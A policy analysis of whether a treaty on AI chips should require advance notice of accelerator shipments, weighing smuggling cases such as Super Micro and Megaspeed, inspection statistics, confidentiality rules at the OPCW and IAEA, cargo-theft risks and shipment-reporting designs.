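Advance notice mainly gives officials time to check a shipment before it leaves. Suppose a server maker announces on 6 May that it will ship 50 racks on 20 May to an unknown company. An official has two weeks to ask the buyer where the racks will go, and to ask the local electricity company whether that building has the 6.5 megawatts they would draw. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the exporting country's customs or licensing office may be able to hold the racks under its own laws. If the official first hears of the delivery on 30 June, the racks may already have been moved to an unknown location.

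Inspectors can also examine the machines at the factory, where technicians can switch them on and use software to read the serial numbers from the chips themselves. The inspectors can then tag or seal the racks so that inspectors at the destination can tell whether the same machines arrived. The United States requires a similar laboratory check for H200-class chips bound for China (Federal Register, 2026), but that check only identifies the hardware and does not show whether the buyer will keep it.

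Notices also give early warning that somebody is filling a data center. If 100 racks go to one address in 20 deliveries over ten weeks, no single delivery would stand out, but an official who adds up the notices could see the pattern after the first four or five. Those racks would hold 7,200 Blackwell GPUs, about as powerful as 18,000 H100s. At the efficiency assumed in the MIRI draft, they could finish the forbidden training run in about 16 hours, so a report that arrives a month later would be little use.

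Finally, advance notice would make an undeclared accelerator evidence of a breach. At present, if inspectors find 72 GPUs in an unexpected warehouse, the owner may have bought them second-hand. If every shipment needed a notice and the GPUs' serial numbers did not appear in any, somebody would have broken the rule, even if it wasn't clear who. A duty to report after delivery would have nearly the same effect, but more slowly, because if police stopped an undeclared truckload on 20 May, the owner could say that the report was not due until 30 June.

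This argument does not cover the 20 million or so chips already in use, because no one filed notices for them. Governments would first need a declaration of existing stock. Without one, the owner of any undeclared chip that was old enough could claim to have had it since before the agreement.

### Missing and false notices

A smuggler will send no notice or a false one. Whether officials learn of it from the paperwork depends mostly on the recipient.

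| What happens | Sender's notice | Recipient's report | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves take the goods on the way | True | None | Yes |
| The seller names a real company that ordered nothing | False | Denial | Yes |
| The buyer confirms goods that went elsewhere | False | False | No |
| The buyer receives the goods, then secretly sends them on | True | True | No |
| Seller and buyer both keep quiet | None | None | No |

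Comparing the two parties' reports on a shipment can expose a dishonest party if the other is honest. This fails if the parties work together to deceive, or if the chips are diverted after an ordinary delivery.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the final user. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and the buyer sent many of them on to China, including at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025.

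One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court. Despite the contractor's plea, the case against these two men remains an allegation. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

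If the allegations are true, a system that matched the two parties' reports would probably have found nothing wrong. The servers often went from the United States to Super Micro's own facilities in Taiwan, and then to the buyer. Super Micro was both sender and recipient of the shipments to Taiwan, so its reports would have agreed. It would then have announced the delivery to the buyer, and the buyer would have truthfully confirmed it, but nobody would have announced the onward shipment to China.

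An official could still have become suspicious by adding up the notices. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, roughly what some resellers asked in 2024, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers. If each draws 10 kilowatts, they need 83 megawatts, not counting cooling. The $510 million worth alone would be 1,700 servers needing 17 megawatts. Few buildings could be supplied with that much extra power in three weeks, so the official would have had reason to ask where the buyer planned to run the servers.

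The best argument for advance notice in this case is that a 14-day rule would have let an official ask this question in mid-April 2025, before the first of those servers left. Under the American rule for reports after export, the exporter could have waited until 31 May to report the April shipments and until 30 June to report the May shipments. By then, if prosecutors are right, the servers had already gone to China.

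However, Super Micro's compliance staff already had much of this information. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how the staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the buyer's orders grew. Prosecutors say that two defendants worked to get the holds removed, and that false leases made the buyer appear to have enough data-center space. If advance notice had been required, an office outside the company would have had the same figures, and a company executive would have found it harder to overrule that office. But the office's staff would still have had to question a lease that looked genuine.

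Inspectors might also have had to recognize fakes. The indictment alleges that the defendants displayed thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the company's auditors, and prepared some of them again for a Commerce Department check in December 2025. An inspector who only counted boxes could have found the right number. A notice listing serial numbers would have helped an inspector who switched on some of the machines and checked their chips' serial numbers against it.

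### The Megaspeed investigation

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to test because the United States has not announced any charges. The Justice and Commerce Departments said in a joint statement (Department of Justice, 2026) that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's records in May 2025 and checked Megaspeed's premises that June. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

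In November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

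Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), servers bought by companies under investigation had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations. They could not settle this from declarations made in Singapore, and needed records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up.

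In July 2025, Singapore asked American officials for help getting information from Super Micro, which had supplied servers relevant to the inquiry. Singapore says it had received little by November 2026. In February 2026, the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

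No court has established what happened to the servers in Malaysia, so it is unclear whether notices from the sender and recipient would have disagreed. If the servers arrived and stayed there, the notices would have agreed and nothing would have been wrong. If they never arrived and the named recipient was honest, the recipient's notice would have been missing, and a Malaysian official could have started asking questions within days. If the recipient confirmed the delivery and later sent the servers on, the notices would have agreed, and an inspector would have had to visit the building to learn that the servers were gone.

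Even if the notices had shown no discrepancy, sharing them would have saved the investigators time. Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only at the June 2025 check, about four months into its own inquiry. With copies of the suppliers' notices, its police could have started from a list of serial numbers instead of waiting 16 months for help. Reports filed after each delivery would have given them the same list, so this case supports reporting each shipment but provides little evidence on whether the reports should come in advance.

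The case also suggests that a false notice could be prosecuted even in a country that does not object to where the chips went. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but between February 2025 and July 2026 it charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud by false representation in buying servers. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the notice was false, and the evidence may be abroad.

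The two cases are not a representative sample of smuggling, since both came to light without a notice system. The Department of Justice counts seventeen defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the current administration, but the number of undetected schemes is unknown.

### Inspecting a random sample

If the seller and buyer tell the same lie, somebody has to go and look, and no office could visit every delivery. Random inspections can still catch a fair amount of cheating. If a share *p* of consignments is falsely declared, each one that inspectors pick has a chance of 1 − *p* of being honest. The chance that all *n* of their picks are honest is about (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one false declaration is about

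1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of declarations are false (*p* = 1%) and inspectors check 100 consignments at random (*n* = 100), the chance of finding at least one false declaration is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63.4%. Inspectors would find one on average, but sometimes they would find two or three and sometimes none. The formula is approximate because it allows the same consignment to be picked twice, which inspectors would not do. For 100 false declarations among 10,000 consignments, the exact figure is 63.6%.

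| Share falsely declared | 50 inspections | 100 inspections | 200 inspections | 300 inspections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 87% | 95% |
| 0.4% | 18% | 33% | 55% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 26% |

The middle row is a guess at the scale of a single large scheme. The 8,300 servers in the Super Micro estimate would hold about 67,000 accelerators, or 0.4% of the roughly 18 million sold worldwide in 2024 and 2025. The guess assumes that all the servers were diverted and that their share of consignments matched their share of chips.

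Inspectors who catch at least one false declaration may still miss most of them. With 200 random inspections among 10,000 consignments, they would find only about 2 of the 100 false ones. Random inspection is much better at catching large smuggling operations than small ones. A smuggler who sent a single false consignment would have a 98% chance of escaping a visit, but one who sent 35 would have only about a 50% chance. If the 8,300 servers had travelled 50 at a time, there would have been 166 consignments, and the chance of at least one visit would have been over 96%.

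All of this assumes the inspectors have a complete list to draw from. If smugglers filed no notice for half of those 100 consignments, the share of false declarations on the list would fall to 0.5%, and 100 inspections would have a 39% chance of finding one. If they filed none, inspectors who picked only from the list would find nothing. Better inspections could lead more smugglers to stop filing. Officials would then have to find the missing chips another way, such as by comparing what factories made with what data centers hold.

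The formula also holds only if inspectors recognise every false declaration they check. If they recognise only one in five, *p* effectively falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of success with 100 inspections falls from 63% to 18%. If smugglers can fool every inspector with replicas, the chance of success is zero.

To catch a buyer who sends goods on, inspectors also have to return some weeks after delivery, unannounced if possible, and the buyer has to let them in. An inspector at Super Micro's loading dock would have seen genuine servers with a real buyer's name on the papers, and an inspector at the buyer's warehouse might have seen the same on the day they arrived.

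Officials can improve their odds of finding a false declaration by choosing whom to visit. If they could narrow the 10,000 consignments to 1,000 that contained 80 of the 100 false declarations, 30 random visits within that group would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. New companies with large orders and no obvious electricity supply would be good candidates for visits. Since smugglers would learn to avoid this profile, some visits should still be chosen at random from all consignments.

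Inspectors would need to sample small orders separately. If they drew from all 212,000 yearly notices in the earlier estimate, the same 100 false declarations would make up only 0.05% of the list, and 100 visits would have less than a 5% chance of finding any of them.

### Whether the destination country helps

Both cases involve American export controls, which are a poor model for a treaty in that China, the chips' alleged destination, had no duty to report them. A Chinese company that received smuggled servers would not have told the Commerce Department, and Beijing has little reason to require it to. American inspectors also depend on the goodwill of the countries that chips pass through. Singapore, for example, describes the June 2025 check at Megaspeed as voluntary.

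Under a treaty that included China, the Chinese recipient would have to report the servers when they arrived. Their serial numbers would match those that the buyer in Southeast Asia had confirmed receiving, but the body that collects the notices would have no notice of a shipment between the two. The OPCW learned of its one unmatched Schedule 1 transfer in the same way. To avoid this discrepancy, the recipient would have to hide the servers from the Chinese government, or the government would have to help hide them.

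Chinese companies would also have less reason to use smugglers if a treaty let them buy accelerators for monitored data centers. They pay middlemen now because American law stops them from buying the same servers openly. Under such a treaty, smugglers would mostly be left with customers who wanted to avoid the monitoring. That market should be smaller, but those are the customers the treaty would most need to catch.

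Advance notice under a treaty is least useful when the sender and the recipient both answer to a government that wants to hide the chips. China makes some of its own accelerators, and the United States will soon assemble many more of its racks at home. If either government told a domestic factory and data center to file nothing, no foreign company would have a record of the delivery, and the body receiving the notices would have no reports to match. Advance notice is most useful when the sender and the recipient answer to different governments.

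## Trade secrets and theft: who would see the notices

An official who is notified of a delivery two weeks ahead knows where and when expensive chips will arrive. Competitors and thieves would both want the information in such a notice, but they want different parts of it. Competitors want to know the buyer and the quantity, which are still useful weeks after the delivery. Thieves need the place and the date, which are of little use to them once the racks are running inside a guarded building. A rule that stops one group may therefore do nothing about the other.

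### What a competitor could learn

A chip company that saw the notices would learn which customers its rival supplies, how much each has ordered and when a new model will first ship. A cloud company would learn how much computing power another is about to add. The notices would also show which shipments were going to a military base or to a contractor for an intelligence agency, unless the drafters exempted those shipments.

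Suppose a server maker files these notices for one address in Ohio. Each rack holds 72 GPUs and draws 130 kilowatts.

| Notice filed | Planned delivery | Racks | GPUs so far | Power so far |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 March | 16 March | 4 | 288 | 0.5 MW |
| 6 April | 20 April | 40 | 3,168 | 5.7 MW |
| 20 April | 4 May | 40 | 6,048 | 10.9 MW |
| 4 May | 18 May | 40 | 8,928 | 16.1 MW |
| 18 May | 1 June | 20 | 10,368 | 18.7 MW |

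The four racks in March look like a trial. By 20 April, a competitor who had read the first three notices would know that 40 racks were now arriving every two weeks. If the local utility had announced a 25-megawatt connection for the site, and cooling and other equipment added 30% to the racks' power draw, the building could hold about 148 racks (25 ÷ 1.3 ÷ 0.13 megawatts per rack). The notices so far cover 84, so the competitor would expect two more deliveries, the last on 1 June. Allowing four weeks for installation, it would predict an opening around 29 June with about 10,650 GPUs, only 3% too many. It would then have ten weeks to cut its prices or sign up customers who might have waited for the new capacity.

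Reports filed after delivery would reveal the same building later. If they were due at the end of the following month, the 4 May delivery might not be reported until 30 June, the day after the opening.

Outsiders can already make such guesses from satellite photographs, building permits and trade records. For example, hardware news sites have found unreleased graphics cards in commercial databases of Indian imports. But Epoch AI could not locate most of the world's frontier AI chips, so competitors would learn a lot from the notices.

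Some of the exposure is easy to avoid by leaving the value of the goods out of the notices, since an office doesn't need it to track where accelerators are. The American NAC form asks for both value and quantity, and anyone who read both could work out what discount a large customer was getting.

Military buyers are a harder problem. If the rule exempted them, a government could hide chips by calling any buyer military. Submarine fuel raises a similar problem under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement. A state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, but it must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity, though not of anything classified about the use. A government could likewise declare that 20,000 accelerators had gone to military sites without listing the addresses. Nobody could check what those accelerators were doing, so its rivals would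 probably accept this only for small numbers.

### How existing systems protect filings

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the OPCW to ask only for the minimum data it needs, and a state can designate anything it supplies as confidential. Staff see confidential data only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW notifies a state at least 30 days before giving an employee clearance to see confidential information about that state.

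These rules protect information from the public better than from other governments. The annex requires the OPCW to share each state's annual declarations, including its Schedule 1 transfers and their recipients, with the other members so that they can judge that state's compliance. If a chip agreement copied this arrangement, Chinese officials would get a yearly list of deliveries to American data centers, and American officials would get one of deliveries to Chinese data centers.

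However, the annex doesn't list the advance notices among the documents to be shared routinely. The OPCW's staff therefore learn of a Schedule 1 transfer roughly 4 to 16 months before the annual declaration is due, depending on when in the year the transfer happens. A chip agreement could use the same delay, although some commercial secrets last longer than four months.

A company that lost money in a leak would have trouble recovering it. The annex exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff, though the director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity. A special commission hears disputes between a state and the organisation. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024), the commission's members planned to practise conciliation and arbitration on a mock case that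 year, presumably because real cases are rare.

OPCW (2008) advises national officials to judge a document's sensitivity by how much damage its disclosure could do to a state or a company, and how much advantage it could give to someone else. The highest class is "highly protected". One country that used to have chemical weapons asked for its name to be classified this way, so the OPCW's report on 2024 still calls it "a State Party". The OPCW has kept the name secret, but outside researchers have long identified the country as South Korea from other evidence. A competitor might work out chip deliveries in the same way.

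Secrecy can also make filings late. States traditionally sent classified papers to The Hague by diplomatic pouch, and the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026) warns that this can delay them. A 14-day notice that spent ten days in a pouch would be nearly useless. A chip system would have to be electronic from the start, so hackers could attack it from anywhere.

The IAEA's rules are stricter about sharing information with other governments. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the agency may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person. It can give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as safeguards require. It can publish a summary only if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. Rivals negotiating over chips would probably prefer this to the chemical rule, although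 the board is made up of governments, including those of the United States and China.

American law also keeps electronic export records confidential unless the Commerce Department decides that secrecy would be against the national interest, and a similar rule covers licence applications. The United States would therefore probably need such a decision, or a new law, before it could forward these records to an international body. Imports by sea get much less protection. US customs releases data from ships' manifests, and companies sell searchable copies, though importers can ask customs to withhold their names. A shipment could therefore appear in one of these databases even if an agreement kept every notice secret.

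### Leaks and disputes

The two international bodies have a decent but imperfect record of keeping information confidential. In 2024, the OPCW counted 10 incidents in which states mishandled confidential information, down from 25 the year before, after it had trained national officials. It also reported many cyberattacks, some aimed at specific staff members.

Spies and hackers have also targeted the OPCW and the IAEA. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in a car parked beside the OPCW's headquarters, and expelled them. In 2012, hackers took the contact details of more than 100 nuclear experts from an old IAEA server and posted them online. Iran has repeatedly accused the IAEA of leaking confidential information about its nuclear programme.

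The best-known dispute at the OPCW was about its investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in 2018. After internal documents leaked, the organisation penalised two inspectors for alleged breaches of confidentiality. TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*, an article very hostile to the OPCW's leadership, reports that one of them successfully challenged his censure at an international tribunal. The case did not involve trade secrets, but critics accused the organisation of using secrecy to hide disagreement among its experts. An office that never published anything about chip shipments could face the same suspicion.

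No leak of a company's Schedule 1 notice or of a nuclear shipment notice seems to have become public. This is only mildly reassuring, because an intelligence service that had read the notices would keep quiet about it.

### Sealed notices

A company that did not trust the receiving body could file a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record that it can open later but cannot alter. The company writes its notice, adds a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. It files only the string. When the receiving body asks, the company hands over the notice and the random number, and the body repeats the calculation. If the strings match, the company cannot have changed the notice since filing, because nobody knows how to find a second text that produces the same string.

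The random number prevents guessing. Without it, 100 likely buyers, 1,000 likely quantities and 60 likely dates would give only 6 million possible notices, and an ordinary computer could try them all within seconds. With a random number of 256 binary digits, there are far too many possibilities to try.

The sender could give the buyer the notice and the random number, and the buyer could file the same string when the goods arrived. Software could then match the two reports without revealing their contents. But one wrong character in the notice changes the whole string, so one wrong serial number would stop a whole consignment from matching, and officials could not see why. The companies could avoid this by sealing each serial number separately.

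A sealed notice gives no early warning, because the office cannot read it. The office could not check an unknown buyer before the racks shipped, or even tell whether the sealed string contained a genuine notice until somebody opened it.

Random inspections would still work. The office could choose 200 strings out of 10,000, require the senders to open them a week before departure and send inspectors to those deliveries. The chance of picking a false declaration would be the same as with readable notices. A sender who refused to open a notice would attract attention. But officials could no longer focus on suspicious buyers.

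Some kinds of commitment can be added together while still sealed. A buyer that had received 40, 40 and 20 racks could reveal only the total and prove that it was 100. The office could enforce a yearly limit without seeing the details of any single delivery, provided it knew which commitments belonged to that buyer.

A compromise would be to seal the buyer's name and address but leave the quantity and the country readable. Officials most want to check the buyer, so this makes sense mainly for governments that would otherwise refuse to file.

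### How thieves find valuable loads

Cargo thieves in the United States and Canada are stealing fewer but more valuable loads. Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) reports that CargoNet, a theft-tracking service owned by the data company Verisk, recorded 2,072 incidents in the first nine months of 2026, 25% fewer than a year earlier. Estimated losses rose 39% to $719 million. That is nearly the total for all of 2025, which was almost $725 million according to Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026).

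In the third quarter of 2026 there were 19 thefts worth $1 million or more, up from nine, and many involved expensive electronics or data-center materials. But thieves took electronics in only 46 of that quarter's 547 incidents, down from 69 a year earlier. FreightWaves' *Cargo thieves are following the AI boom* says AI infrastructure still accounts for a small part of cargo theft.

A single loss can be very large. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the theft of more than $7 million worth of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse in December 2024, within a day of their scheduled delivery to Super Micro. In July 2025, police in Reno, Nevada, reported the theft of a truckload of semiconductors and Apple products worth about $15 million. They found the trailer empty in California two weeks later. In April 2026, according to TechSpot,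 thieves allegedly took 34,560 optical transceiver cables and 96 network switch modules on their way from Mississippi to Texas.

No treaty required advance notice of these deliveries, so the thieves must have found them another way. The timing of the Super Micro theft suggests that somebody knew the schedule, but it could have been luck.

The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes one method. Thieves send a freight broker a link to a fake website and take control of the broker's computer. They use the broker's account to post invented loads on the online boards where trucking companies look for work. When a company bids, they send it a malicious link too and take over its accounts. Finally, they bid for real loads in that company's name, hire drivers who may not know anything is wrong, and change the destination.

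A hacked email account can also show thieves which shipments are worth stealing. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) notes that computer equipment worth several million dollars often travels as ordinary dry freight. The Truckers Report's *Cargo Thieves Shift Tactics* says that thieves search public load boards and logistics data for valuable shipments. David Warrick, an executive at the supply-chain security firm Overhaul, told Rogelberg that criminal groups also have people working as drivers and warehouse operators.

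Some thieves don't need documents to find their targets. The U.S. Department of Justice described a gang that watched warehouses, followed the trucks that left and stole them when the drivers stopped to rest or refuel. The gang carried out at least 14 thefts. In one or more of them, it took virtual reality headsets worth over $2 million from a Meta facility.

Better information helps thieves, but they already have several sources of it. A notice might also help the victims of a few of these frauds. If a caller posing as the buyer asked a warehouse to send 20 racks to a different company, the new recipient would not match the notice, and the racks would have to stay in the warehouse for another 14 days. A notice would not stop a driver from stealing the load, but the police would have a list of serial numbers, and the thieves could not easily sell the accelerators to a data center that had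 to report what it received.

### What the nuclear figures show

Radioactive material is also vulnerable to theft during transport. Nuclear News reports that the IAEA's database contains 730 thefts or attempted thefts from 1993 to 2025, and that almost 55% of them, about 400, happened during authorised transport. In the past decade, that share was nearly 70%. The material has not been recovered in more than 59% of the transport cases, or nearly 240.

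These figures do not show that notices caused any thefts. Most of the material that states reported stolen or missing was radioactive sources used in industry, materials analysis or medicine, and the IAEA asks for advance notice only of the two most dangerous categories of source. The IAEA thinks thieves may take such devices to sell them, if only as scrap metal. Some thieves presumably wanted the van and didn't know what was in it. Showing that notices caused thefts would require comparing similar shipments with and without them, which the published figures don't allow.

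The thefts are also rare. States report about 12 transport cases a year out of some 20 million shipments, or roughly one in 1.6 million. The true rate must be higher, since reporting to the database is voluntary, but it would have to be far higher to suggest that moving the material is reckless.

### How nuclear shippers keep their timetables secret

In its recommendations on physical protection, the IAEA advises shippers to tell as few people as possible about a movement in advance, and to vary times and routes so that outsiders cannot predict them. The IAEA's *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes* recommends that nobody at a nuclear plant both handle material and update its records. A server maker could apply the same idea by not letting the employee who files a notice also choose the driver.

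American rules on spent reactor fuel deal most directly with the problem of notifying officials without informing thieves. A shipper must notify the governor of every state on the route, at least seven days ahead by post or four days ahead by other means. The governor's office must protect the schedule until ten days after the fuel enters the state or, for a related series of shipments, ten days after the last one does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not keep the routes and quantities secret, so a resident can find out that fuel will pass through town but not on which day.

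Many officials can therefore know a shipment date in advance without it becoming public. But the comparison with chips is only partly fair, because a box of accelerators is much easier to steal and sell than spent fuel, which has few buyers and travels under armed guard in casks that weigh 20 tonnes or more.

The ten-day delay would also protect chip companies from thieves but not from competitors. In the invented Ohio series, the last delivery is on 1 June, so an office that followed the spent-fuel rule could release all five dates on 11 June. The racks would be safely indoors by then, but the opening would still be 18 days away.

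### More readers, more risk

Advance notices would help thieves only if they learned the shipping schedule, and sending a notice to a receiving body does not make it public. But each additional person who can read the notices might sell or lose the information, and hackers could target any new database that stores it.

Suppose 50 people already know about a delivery, including staff at the seller, the buyer, the trucking company, the broker and the insurer. If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9% (1 − 0.999^50). Adding 20 officials raises it to 6.8%, and adding 500 raises it to 42%. The 0.1% is invented, but the risk depends on whether the office lets only a small team read each notice or sends copies to every member government.

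This calculation leaves out a worse danger, which is that a hacker who breaks into the receiving body's computers might see everybody's loads, not just one freight broker's. With 10,000 bulk consignments a year and 14 days' notice, the database would list about 380 future consignments at any time. At 3,600 accelerators per consignment and $31,000 per accelerator, each consignment would be worth about $112 million. A three-day notice period would cut the number listed to about 80.

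Losing one truckload of 1,000 accelerators would cost $31 million, so six extra thefts of that size a year would double the scheme's estimated running cost of $180 million. That would be a large increase in theft, since CargoNet recorded only 19 thefts of $1 million or more in one quarter, across all goods. But a single breach of an unprotected database could make those extra thefts possible.

### Comparing the remedies

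The drafters could reduce these risks in several ways, and each takes something away from the inspectors.

| Remedy | Whom it mainly stops | What it costs inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Give a week instead of a date | Thieves | They must ask for the exact day |
| Leave out the route | Thieves | They cannot easily meet the goods on the way |
| Restrict who can read notices | Both | Fewer people might notice a problem |
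| Delay release to other governments | Competitors | Other governments cannot check the office's work until later |

Giving a range of dates instead of the exact date seems the best trade-off. A thief who knew only that a truck would leave in the week of 18 May would have to watch the factory for days. Inspectors need the exact date only for the deliveries they decide to visit, and could ask for it a few days before. If they visited 2% of 10,000 bulk consignments a year, the database would contain 200 exact dates instead of 10,000. The sender would still have to keep the racks until the 14 days were over.

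Leaving the route out of the notices would sacrifice little, but it would also do less to prevent theft. Claims Journal lists warehouses and distribution centers as the most common places for cargo theft, followed by truck stops, and a thief who knows which warehouse to target doesn't need the route. The MIRI draft would require agreed routes for international transfers, but the office could keep them in a separate file for the few inspectors who planned to meet the truck.

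Restricting access to the notices protects against both thieves and competitors. Software could screen every notice, while staff could open only those for the countries they work on. The American and Chinese council in the MIRI draft could receive the number of unexplained discrepancies and the details of serious cases, without seeing every order Nvidia or Huawei shipped. But if too few people had access, notices could pile up unread, as they have in the drug-precursor system.

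Delaying the release of notices is the main protection for trade secrets. A year's delay would have hidden the Ohio data center until well after it opened. Some secrets, such as a supplier's list of regular customers, would need to stay hidden longer, and the office could keep them sealed unless an investigator needed them.

With these precautions, theft is a weak reason to reject advance notice. Trade secrets are a stronger one, because the most capable thief of commercial information is a rival government, which can spend years trying to hack an office or recruit somebody inside it. How much the notices add to that risk depends on what else the agreement requires. The MIRI draft's technical body would soon learn the size of the Ohio data center anyway, from its inspections and its register of large chip clusters. The notices would add the supplier's name and a few months' warning. Those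 are worth protecting, but a company would give away much more by letting the inspectors in.

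## Reporting totals instead of single shipments

The office that collects the notices would have much less to read if companies reported many movements together. They could do this through forecasts, periodic totals, a quantity limit, exemptions for trusted recipients, or notice at a single point in the supply chain.

This comparison of the designs uses the same 12 million accelerators a year as before. Sending one notice per consignment would take about 212,000 notices a year: 10,000 for bulk deliveries, 150,000 for single servers and 52,000 for boxes of repairs. The comparison also assumes that 1,000 companies make, sell or run accelerators on a large scale, and that 1,000 pairs of supplier and recipient trade regularly. Both of those figures are guesses.

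### Quarterly forecasts

Under a forecast rule, each supplier states before each quarter how many accelerators it expects to send to each recipient. After the quarter, it reports how many it sent, and the recipient confirms the number.

Forecasts would give officials earlier warning than any other design. If an official learned on 31 March that an unknown company expected 3,600 GPUs in June, they would have at least two months to look into it, instead of two weeks. American nuclear plants already file something similar. Under *Inventory change reports*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, operators attach notes to their accounting reports that can describe planned operations, including the date of the next stock-take.

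However, forecasts are often wrong for innocent reasons. If a building's cooling system is late, a server maker that forecast 10,000 GPUs for April to June might send 7,000 and ship the rest in July. From the filings alone, an official could not tell whether the other 3,000 had been delayed or sold to somebody else.

Forecasts also save work only when the same companies trade often. The 1,000 regular pairs would file 8,000 forecasts and corrections a year. But if the 150,000 buyers of single servers each needed one forecast and one correction, that would add 300,000 filings, more than the notices they replaced. Distributors also can't forecast sales to customers who haven't contacted them yet.

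Forecasts are the worst design for protecting trade secrets. In the invented Ohio example, a competitor reading the notices had to work out the data center's size from a series of deliveries, but a forecast filed on 31 March would have listed all 140 racks due between April and June in one line.

### Monthly and yearly totals

If each of the 1,000 companies reported only its total receipts and shipments, they would file 12,000 reports a year with monthly reporting and 1,000 with yearly reporting.

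Reporting totals suits rules that limit totals. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to users in the United States. A company that has shipped 400,000 to U.S. users can therefore send 200,000 to China and Macau. A shipment of 3,600 would be legal if it were the first of the year but illegal if 199,000 had already gone there, so nobody can judge it without the running totals.

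The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have needed similar totals. It set quotas for individual countries at 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

Totals cost less and reveal less than notices of each shipment, but an office can't work out individual deliveries from them. If it receives notices instead, it can add them up and check the same limits. Totals also hide errors that cancel out. If 500 accelerators vanish from one delivery and a clerk counts 500 in another delivery twice, the company's total is still correct.

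As in the chemical declarations, a delivery that leaves in one reporting period and arrives in the next creates a discrepancy even though nothing is missing. Monthly reports would have twelve cut-off dates a year instead of one, but the sending and receiving companies could avoid the problem by both using the date on the shipping papers.

### Checking a total against a count

A total is more useful when inspectors can compare it with what is in the building. In the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), the basic unit for this is the "material balance area", which is usually a whole plant. The operator reports material that crosses the boundary of the area, but not ordinary movements inside it, and counts the contents from time to time. The accounts then rest on two sums:

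book inventory = previous count + receipts − shipments

material unaccounted for = book inventory − new count

Suppose a data center starts the year with 50,000 accelerators, receives 20,000 and ships 5,000. Its book inventory is 65,000. If a count finds 64,200, then 800 are unaccounted for. At $31,000 each, they are worth about $25 million.

A plant that processes uranium powder expects some difference between the recorded and measured amounts, because its measurements are imprecise. A site that handles separate items normally expects none, and accelerators are separate items. Even so, the IAEA treats the missing amount as an estimate of how much somebody could have diverted, not as proof of diversion.

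The shortfall of 800 accelerators has several possible explanations. A truck may have arrived short, 5,800 accelerators may have left instead of 5,000, or a thief may have emptied a storeroom. The opening count may also have been 800 too high, in which case nothing is missing. The reported totals would be the same in each case. If the 20,000 arrived in ten deliveries, the official doesn't know which one to ask about, or whether the shortfall came from a delivery at all.

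Sloppy repair records probably wouldn't explain the gap. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 65,000 accelerators would remove about 290 a year and replace most of them.

**Adding serial numbers.** The site could instead start with a list of 50,000 serial numbers, add those in each delivery and remove those in each outgoing shipment. When inspectors scan the 64,200 accelerators in the building, 800 numbers on the list have no match. If 790 of them came from a delivery on 14 March, the official can start by investigating that delivery. The accelerators may have gone missing before or after they arrived, and the list can show which only if staff scanned the delivery when they unloaded it.

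Serial numbers also expose swaps and double counting. If the owner sends away 800 new accelerators and replaces them with 800 old ones, the count is still 65,000, but inspectors checking serial numbers would find 800 they didn't expect. An owner with two data centers could also truck machines from one to the other between inspections so that inspectors count them twice. Inspectors would then find the same serial numbers at both sites.

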